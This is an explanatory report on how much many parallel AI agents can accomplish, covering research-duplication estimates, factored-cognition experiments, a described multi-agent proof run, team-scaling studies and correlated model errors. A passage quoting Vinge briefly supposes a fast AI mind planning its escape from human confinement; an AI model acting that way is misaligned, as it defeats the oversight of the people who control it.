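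Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the loss "stepping on toes". It can be accidental, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement to inkjet printers, or deliberate, as when companies race to patent a faster chip. They estimated a plausible minimum for λ of about 0.5 by multiplying the yearly return on research spending (at least 30%) by research's share of output (at least 2.2%), then dividing by productivity growth (1.25%).

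Other economists have used both higher and lower values. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) assumed that λ was 1, then repeated the analysis with 0.75. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates, got an average of around 0.2, and found some sign that journals had favoured certain results.

| λ | Source | Progress with 1,000 times as many workers | Increase in workers that doubles the pace |
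|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bloom and colleagues, main analysis | 1,000 times as fast | 2-fold |
| 0.75 | Bloom and colleagues, second analysis | 178 times as fast | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | Jones and Williams, plausible minimum | 32 times as fast | 4-fold |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, average | 4 times as fast | 32-fold |

The range is wide partly because research effort is hard to measure. For chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues found that the available measures often fit the data no better than a λ of zero, which would mean research effort has no effect. A low estimate may therefore reflect a poor measure of effort rather than real duplication.

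Records of long-run growth don't settle the matter either, because they mainly reveal the ratio of λ to β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that β is 3.1 for the whole economy if λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, the same record would imply a β of about 1.55. Both pairs of numbers fit the past equally well, but if the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold, progress would at first be 1,000 times as fast if λ is 1 and about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

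Nobody has observed an increase of that kind. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, or roughly 36-fold over 85 years. The exponent λ may also fall as the number of workers rises. In the battery job, the effective λ is 0.45 when going from one copy to ten, but only 0.09 when going from ten to 100. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not assume a constant λ in its model of AI research. Extra research effort may add less and less if the supply of data or of computing power for experiments does not keep up.

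Copies working for one operator could avoid much accidental duplication by recording what each is trying. Rival companies would still race each other, and copies of one model may also tend to have the same ideas.

### Factored cognition

All these formulas assume that someone knows how to divide the job. "Factored cognition" is the idea that people or AIs can solve hard intellectual problems by breaking them into small pieces, each understandable without knowing anything about the rest. Ought, a research organisation, studied the idea with human volunteers. One hope was that a developer could build a very capable system from many copies of a simple AI it already trusted, each doing a little of the work.

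*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in late 2018 in which 103 programmers took turns on 40 mathematical programming problems. Each player had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone new to the problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The group spent 48 hours in total and solved four problems. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that no player found in their ten minutes.

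One of the players later wrote that some turns began with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and that reading the document could take the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress on self-contained tasks, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The low success rate is weak evidence against dividing problems, because the 48 hours come to 72 minutes per problem, which might not have been enough for one person either. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone. The players also worked one after another, so the experiment did not measure how much time people save by working at the same time. AI agents would lose less time at each handover, since they can read ten pages in seconds, but they would still need notes that make the next step clear.

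Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

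Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The method classified 65% of claims correctly with one layer of evidence and 69% with two, a difference of just one correct answer (33 versus 34). Ought chose the scoring settings after seeing the data, and with other settings the accuracy for two layers fell as low as 55%. The experiment therefore shows that judges can catch some bad arguments one step at a time, but it doesn't show that longer chains of steps work better.

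The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. A review of the film called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The evidence that they were older was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression, but anyone who read the whole review would have seen the error.

Small errors also add up. EleutherAI gave GPT-3, a 2020 language model, arithmetic problems with one, two and three levels of brackets. GPT-3 got 66%, 39% and 17% of them right when it worked in steps, compared with 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered directly. Accuracy fell quickly even with steps because a single mistake spoils the answer. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but these still add up over longer jobs. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, all 100 will be right only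 37% of the time. If other copies check every step and catch nine errors in ten, that rises to 90%. Checking is one of the better uses for spare copies, as long as they do not all miss the same errors.

### How well different kinds of work divide

The table lists four kinds of work, starting with the one that gains most from extra copies.

| Work | What copies can do at the same time | What still takes time |
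|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Read different documents | Combining the findings |
| Searching for bugs | Examine different parts of a program | Bugs that appear only after someone fixes another |
| Proving a theorem | Try different approaches, or prove separate parts of a known plan | Ideas that depend on earlier ideas |
| Running a clinical trial | Compare designs and analyse data | Recruiting patients and following their health |

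Copies can divide up reading almost perfectly if each document makes sense alone. But splitting a single document into short passages can destroy its meaning, as Ought's film reviews show.

Adding copies speeds up a search for bugs even if nobody knows where to look, because only one copy has to succeed and running the program can confirm what it found. If one attempt has a 1% chance of finding a certain bug, 100 independent attempts made at the same time have a 63% chance and 500 have a 99% chance, and they take no longer than one attempt.

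Proofs combine this kind of search with steps in a fixed order. Suppose a theorem needs 30 ideas, each of which makes sense only after the one before, and a copy has a 1% chance of finding the next idea in a day. One copy would need about 3,000 days. A thousand copies that shared each success would almost always find the next idea within a day and finish in about 30 days. A million copies would also need 30 days. If the copies worked 50 times as fast, they would need about 14 hours.

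Most of the time in a clinical trial is spent waiting. Suppose a trial takes six months to design, 18 months to recruit patients, 30 months to follow them and six months to analyse. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the trial would still take 48 months instead of 60. Using three times as many hospitals might cut recruitment to six months, but the patients would still need 30 months of follow-up.

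Choosing better drugs to test could save more time. If each trial took five years, half of them failed, and a company could run only one at a time, it would need two trials on average, or ten years, to find a drug that works. If AI raised the success rate to three-quarters, the average would fall to six years and eight months, even if each trial still took five years.

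## What has happened when many AI agents worked on one problem?

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 copies of one model to solve a mathematical problem, and it published detailed figures for the run. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions could reach unlimited speed within a finite time, a breakdown they call a singularity. The question was one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the institute had offered $1 million for the answer since 2000.

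### The Navier–Stokes run

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since August 28 when, on September 1, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set the model to work on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems. Each agent could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The agents worked in groups of different sizes and could message others in their group.

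The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that the motion always stays smooth, and versions C and D state that it can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that some agents worked towards each possible answer.

OpenAI also set the agents some easier problems. One was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction (viscosity). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity even when no outside force acts on it. This result persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof, and switched to a further trained version of the model once it was available.

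The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that solved the problem received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it. The proof establishes versions C and D. It describes how a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest spinning in a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit.

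Even in this run, some steps had to wait for others. The Euler proof took about 50 of the 88 hours, so the agents that built on it had at most about 38 hours left. Starting with 10,000 more agents on Navier–Stokes would not have produced the Euler proof any sooner.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If the group of 10,000 did all of this, each agent averaged 270 messages and 13 million tokens, or about 48,000 tokens per message. A person would need more than an hour and a half to think that much. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs, so if each message had one reader, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged one. The agents mostly worked alone, which avoided much of the communication that slows large human teams.

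Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, partly using OpenAI's tools. As Willison recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had started on a similar approach only after hearing of their progress, and asked whether its model had trained on their sessions. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out.

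Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had built solutions with singularities by combining an infinite series of smooth solutions. But the outside force in their solutions was irregular, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents closed this gap. Buckmaster wrote that "almost nobody" else was working on the approach, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. So other mathematicians had spent many person-years on methods that the proof did not use.

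### How much human work was it?

At 240,000 tokens per working day, the rate based on the speed of human thought, 130 billion tokens equal about 540,000 days of work, or 2,200 person-years of 250 days each. GPT-5 used 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of METR's software tasks. At that rate, 130 billion tokens equal about 65 to 650 person-years.

Counting hours gives a similar answer. Ten thousand agents running for the full 88 hours would work 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The true total was probably lower, since many of the agents joined partway through.

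Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computing at several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, with Navier–Stokes accounting for $6.5 million. If the Navier–Stokes run did 65 to 650 person-years of work, it would have cost $10,000 to $100,000 per person-year at that price.

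Nobody has measured how many of this model's tokens match a day of a mathematician's research, and the rates for inner speech and for software may both be far off. The count also includes the tokens that agents spent on hopeless approaches. Even a perfect conversion would measure only the agents' effort, not what they achieved. Two thousand mathematicians might have worked for a year without finding the proof, even if three who knew Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method well might have found it on their own.

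More than half of the total of 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI announced a solution to only one of the six open Millennium problems. The five unsolved problems also count under DeepMind's criterion for superintelligence.

OpenAI also gives no figures for a run on Navier–Stokes with 100 or 1,000 agents, so readers can't tell whether the last 9,000 agents were essential, saved a few hours or made no difference.

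### Results from far fewer agents

The Euler proof took at most about 5,000 agent-hours, or 2.5 years of full-time work for one person. That is less than 1% of the upper limit for Navier–Stokes. Euler was probably the easier problem, since many mathematicians already believed that the Euler equations could produce singularities, while Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed this of Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI's researchers chose how many agents to use on each problem, so these figures don't measure how many each one needed.

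Buckmaster and Alpöge worked as a pair, with help from several AI models. They made slow progress for most of a year, until a breakthrough on August 15. A week later they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can produce a singularity under an outside force.

In November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge was the only mathematician working on it with Anthropic's model Claude, and described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This shows that a result at least as famous as OpenAI's did not need a team of researchers to choose the problems, move agents between them and pool their ideas. It does not show that a single copy of Claude was enough, because one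 person can direct many copies.

### Splitting one budget among several agents

To find out what extra agents contribute, an experimenter has to vary their number or organisation and keep everything else the same. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They ran each model alone and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the other three, the agents talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The members of each team shared a total budget equal to a single agent's, an average of 4,800 tokens.

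The table gives a single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and how much higher or lower the teams' rates were in relative terms.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
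| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, but the results varied widely. In one extreme case, the task was to judge a company merger. One agent could read the news, another could read the official filings, and a third could study the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in turn and did not study any of it in enough depth.

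The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked what materials were available, and a third did the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and messages between the agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

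Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This makes sense, because a team has less room to improve on an agent that already does well, while communication takes just as much effort. Fifteen of 16 combinations of model and task set fitted the rule on the software and command-line tasks. But the 45% figure is at best a rough guide. The best kind of team outperformed a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical evidence is also weak, because there were only six sets of tasks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results within each set, the link between the single agent's success and the effect of adding agents was no longer statistically significant.

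Most of the teams were small. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven when its agents talked directly to one another.

### Giving every agent a full budget

A company with spare chips can give each added agent as much computing power as the first. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave each agent 12 hours and compared 100 agents working separately, in ten teams of ten, and in one team of 100. Each team shared a forum and had no manager. The 12 tasks ranged from writing fast code for graphics chips to formalising mathematics. A program scored every attempt, and only the best score counted.

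Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. The gain was largest in formalising mathematics, where the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 points out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 55. Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 on four tasks. It lost to the ten small teams on all four, by 8% to 30%, and on two it also did worse than the best of 100 separate agents.

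They explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve,

expected best score = μ + σ × a(N)

where μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation (how widely scores vary), and N is the number of attempts. An attempt can come from one agent or one team. The factor a(N) is how many standard deviations above average the best of N attempts will be. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

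On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula then gives:

- Best of 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- Best of ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

The measured advantage was 17%, compared with a predicted 13%. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from variation between attempts. It can win only if its average is higher than the best score of the ten small teams.

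The formula also shows that running very large numbers of separate agents adds little. The best of 10,000 attempts is expected to be about 3.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. On this task, going from 100 to 10,000 separate agents would raise the expected best score by about 16 points. Putting 100 agents into teams of ten raises it by ten points without extra resources.

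Teams did better because their members learned from one another. On the same task, a team of ten scored an average of ten points more than the best of ten agents working separately. Agents posted what they had tried, with tags such as WIN and FAIL, and built on each other's results. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes.

Such copying can harm a large team, because all the agents soon work on the same approach instead of looking for a better one. But the evidence on large teams is limited, since Wang and colleagues ran each size above ten only one to five times. The largest teams might also have done better with a better forum, because the index listed only the newest and unread posts. OpenAI's run combined separate groups with occasional pooling of ideas, which these results broadly support, but the group that succeeded was a hundred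 times larger than any team in the experiment.

Adding a manager made the teams worse. On a task about groundwater, the best of ten teams with a manager scored 68.4, below the 76.5 average of teams without one. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about each other's discoveries only through it. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in financial analysis, where teams with a coordinator did best. A coordinator probably helps when someone has to combine separate findings into one answer, and hurts when every agent is trying to improve the same solution.

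Wang and colleagues also tested whether extra time could replace extra agents. On the network task, letting an agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score by less than one point. Having two agents work for six hours each used the same total agent time and raised the average by more than five points. Apparently, the first agent had run out of good approaches, and the second tried different ones.

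Many weak agents could sometimes replace a few strong ones. At equal cost, teams of agents running the small model beat five agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. Sol's scores varied little from run to run, so extra attempts didn't help it much.

### Finishing sooner

These experiments gave agents a fixed budget or a fixed time and measured the quality of the result. An operator may instead want the same result sooner. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, observe that teams of agents are often slower than one agent, and blame two costs. Each worker has to rediscover what the planning agent already knows, and someone has to make the separate pieces consistent. Working in parallel saves time only if

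slowest part + rediscovery + making consistent < sum of all parts

Suppose a textbook has six chapters that each take an agent ten minutes to write. Splitting the work among agents adds five minutes for rediscovery and eight for making the parts consistent. One agent needs 60 minutes for the chapters, while six agents need 10 + 5 + 8 = 23. The book also has four appendices that take three minutes each. One agent needs 12 minutes for these, while four agents need 3 + 5 + 8 = 16. The fastest plan is to write the chapters in parallel and leave the appendices to one agent.

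Lin and colleagues built a system that makes this choice for each stage of a job. It also starts every worker as a copy of the planning agent's session, which removes most of the rediscovery, and sets shared conventions before the workers begin. On nine writing and programming tasks, it finished 2.6 times faster on average than Anthropic's Claude Code on its own. Both used the same underlying model and produced work of about the same quality. Two other systems that ran agents in parallel, MacNet and Flow, produced fewer words per second than Claude Code.

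One task was to write a mathematics reference with six chapters and four appendices full of cross-references. The system produced 45 to 51 words a second when one agent wrote the appendices, and 34 to 41 when four agents wrote them at the same time. On four of the tasks, writing in parallel wherever possible reduced average output by about a third.

The models were poor at predicting how long a job would take them but much better at predicting how many tokens they would write, so the system plans with predicted token counts. These leave out time spent waiting for tools, so planning this way would work less well for a job such as testing software.

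Finishing faster usually takes more tokens. Genewein and colleagues point to 2026 research by Toby Ord and by Qi and colleagues on this trade-off, which depends on how well the task divides and how the agents are organised. A programming test in *AgentRoom* (2026) shows that extra agents can use more computing time without finishing sooner. One agent worked for 550 seconds, and an AI judge gave its program a score of 0.544. Two agents sharing a workspace took about as long, used twice the computing time and scored 0.669. Three used almost three times as much computing time as one and scored 0.553, hardly better than one. Two agents that worked in parallel and merged their programs scored only 0.456. This was a single task, so the best number of agents might be different for another program.

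Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents write eight web applications. The average number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose as coordination took more tokens per agent. The total number of tokens rose throughout. A team of eight may not produce the best software or finish first.

Using more tokens can also help with only the easier part of a job. In *AsynCodeBench* (2026), a team of agents running the model Nemotron-3.5 passed 32.9% of a program's tests, compared with 29.0% for one agent. But the score for handling parts of a program that depend on one another stayed at about 1%.

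### A large software project

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. They converted about 535,000 lines, or almost 49,000 a day. Reading the new code at one line a second would take more than 13 hours a day, so the engineer must have relied on automatic checks for most of it.

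Converting a program is better suited to many agents than designing one. The old version already defines what each part should do and how the parts fit together, so agents can translate different files at the same time. They can also run both versions on the same input and compare the results. With a new program, someone first has to make the design decisions that everything else depends on.

Searching software for faults is also easy to divide among many agents. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

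### Which tasks gained from more agents

The clearest successes came on tasks where a program could check the answer. Lean verified the Navier–Stokes proof, and a program scored every attempt in Wang and colleagues' experiment. An operator with such a check can run many agents and keep the best result, but failures can end up in the answer if nothing checks for them. In Kim and colleagues' teams of separate agents, a program joined all the answers without comparing them. Those teams succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 47% for single agents.

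Teams of agents tended to fail when the parts of a task depended on each other, which explains the losses in Minecraft and the slower writing of the appendices. Difficulty mattered less, since the financial and Minecraft tasks were almost equally complex by Kim and colleagues' measure, but teams gained 81% on the financial tasks and lost at least 39% on the Minecraft tasks.

Extra agents also helped most where a single agent usually failed but sometimes made progress. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams clearly beat single agents on harder tasks but added little on tasks that were easy for the model, where one agent soon reached the top score. OpenAI's unsolved Millennium problems suggest that adding agents may not help if none of them makes any progress.

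An operator can test a task for these features before paying for thousands of agents. After a few runs with single agents and a few with small teams, the operator can put the averages and standard deviations into Wang and colleagues' formula to estimate roughly what more agents would add. The formula is less reliable when many attempts fail completely or reach the maximum score. It also requires a way to score the results. The finance ministry that wanted one report on its country's banks would have no program to pick the best of 1,000 drafts, so its officials would have to judge them.

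## Are a million copies of one model as good as a million different experts?

If a finance ministry asked 1,000 copies of one model to each write a report on its country's banks, all 1,000 reports might omit the same risk. A thousand human experts would be less likely to all miss it, because they trained in different places and have seen different things go wrong. But some of the experts would be much weaker than others, while the copies would all be equally able.

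### Can numbers replace ability?

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that thinks faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He still thought speed mattered, and argued that people could not confine a mind that thought a million times faster than they did. Such a mind would have about a year to plan its escape in every half-minute.

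Vinge's remark is about speed, but it applies equally to a million dogs thinking side by side. Its weakness as an argument about AI is that dogs cannot write down what they learn for other dogs to build on. People can, and they got from stone tools to quantum mechanics with brains much like those of their Stone Age ancestors. Copies of a human-level AI could also build on each other's work, and Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Vinge's example is more persuasive for problems requiring an idea none of the copies could grasp.

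In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each of their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd made its decisive mistake on its 54th move, and later computer analysis proved that it could still have drawn after its 50th.

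Some of the 50,000 people in the crowd had more influence than others. The organisers had appointed four young players to recommend moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, found a new idea on the tenth move and kept a record of everyone's suggestions and the best replies to them. The voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Grandmasters and chess programs also helped the crowd. Their opponent, Kasparov, read the crowd's public discussions during the game.

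The result is only weak evidence that ability beats numbers, since the crowd came close to a draw. But the crowd did well largely by finding and following its strongest members, so the game is weak evidence for numbers too. A million copies of one model would have no stronger member like Krush to follow. They would differ only by chance, because a language model picks each token partly at random.

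### Counting independent opinions

Averaging many opinions improves accuracy when their errors differ. If 100 people guess the weight of a parcel, some guess too high and others too low, and the errors mostly cancel. If they all read the same faulty scale, nothing cancels. Statisticians who work with surveys use a formula for cases between these extremes:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of opinions and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two of them. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The effective number is how many fully independent opinions would give an equally precise average. For a million copies with an error correlation of 0.1, it is

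1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

Bay and Yearick (2026) call the limit of 1/ρ the "correlation ceiling" in *When More Sampling Hurts*. The table gives the effective number for several correlations.

| Error correlation | 10 opinions | 100 opinions | A million opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

People's errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. By the same formula, a million such people would count as only about three to ten independent opinions. The disadvantage of using a million copies instead of a million people would therefore be smaller than the drop from a million to ten suggests.

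The formula is exact for averages but can mislead about votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which all the agents sometimes copy one shared answer and otherwise vote independently. If each agent is right 60% of the time and they all copy one answer 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.1, so the formula counts a million agents as ten independent ones. Yet the million agents' majority is right 96% of the time, because it is almost never wrong when they vote independently. A majority of ten independent agents would be right only 73% of the time.

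Shared misconceptions are more harmful. If every copy is more likely to be wrong than right on 40% of questions, a vote among a million copies will give the wrong answer to nearly all of those questions.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. The corresponding figures for people, over this and two similar tasks, were 4.0 to 5.8 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people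 did not choose.

The 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also tended to make the same mistakes. When several of them got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As the table shows, a majority vote among them was hardly ever better than the best single model.

| Task | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
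|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be common to all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

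Spiro found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events. That makes the three equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from how Spiro measured errors. Two forecasters who both give a 60% chance to something that does not happen have the same error, even if they had different reasons.

Researchers disagree about how alike the models are on questions with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

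*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Against this stricter baseline, the excess similarity is smaller but still present. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have made the same comparison since ancient Greece. Neither team measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be, so their results don't show whether the models are more repetitive than people.

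Copies of a model can give more similar answers after they confer. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies ended with about as much variety as 1.2 equally common answers, but nearly all of them had agreed before reading anything. On mathematical word problems, 30 copies that debated ended with the variety of 1.8 answers, while 30 that only reconsidered their own work kept the variety of about six. Some of that extra variety came from a wider range of wrong answers. Still, the loss of variety is a reason to keep some agents apart, as OpenAI did with its separate groups on the Navier–Stokes problem.

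### Many tries, with and without a checker

The copies' errors are correlated largely because the same questions are hard for all of them. On any one question, copies that do not communicate make almost independent attempts. Bay and Yearick found a correlation below 0.001 between a small model's repeated attempts at the same problem, after accounting for the problem's difficulty.

Independent attempts are very useful when someone can recognise a right answer. If each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

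1 − (1 − p)^n

If one copy of a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 copies will solve it. With 30,000 copies the chance is 95%, and with a million, success is practically certain. But if the problem requires something the model can't do, even a million copies won't solve it.

Averaging p over many problems makes the result look better than it is. Suppose half the problems in a set have a 2 in 10,000 chance of success and the other half have none. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but 10,000 attempts at each problem would solve only 43% of the set.

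Without a checker, an operator has to choose among the attempts another way, such as taking the most common answer. Bay and Yearick compared results with and without a checker, using published records of small and medium-sized models from 2024. The models in the first two rows made 10,000 attempts at each problem, and the one in the last row made 256.

| Model and problems | One attempt right | Most common answer right | At least one attempt right |
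|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, school mathematics | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, competition mathematics | 27% | 45% | 88% |

In the last row, voting had produced nearly all its benefit by 64 attempts. A perfect checker would have almost doubled the final score, because at least one attempt had the right answer for 88% of the problems.

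Voting can still improve a weak model's answers. The 1B model got only 20% of the problems right in more than half its attempts, but its most common answer was right for 45%. This happens when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 5%, a large vote will be right. But if 40% of attempts agree on one wrong answer, adding copies makes the result worse, because a single copy is still right 30% of the time while a vote of 1,000 copies is almost always wrong.

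A checker that makes occasional mistakes may also be too unreliable when there are very many attempts. Suppose a set of software tests accepts every correct program and one in every 1,000 wrong programs. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a correct program, 10,000 copies will produce on average one correct program and about ten wrong ones that pass. An engineer who picks one of the accepted programs at random has about a 9% chance of getting a correct one. A proof checked in Lean doesn't have this problem, although someone still has to check that it proves the intended theorem.

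The value of a million copies depends heavily on the job. They could make a million attempts at a proof and keep one that passes a check. They could write a million forecasts of next year's inflation, but nobody could pick out the best until the year was over, and the average of all million might be hardly more accurate than the average of ten.

### What copies can do that people cannot

An employer can fill every post with the best available model. Where models make the same mistakes, this is often better than using several different models. On questions about Colombian law, for example, the best model alone got 90.5% right, while the vote of all 15 models got 84.3%.

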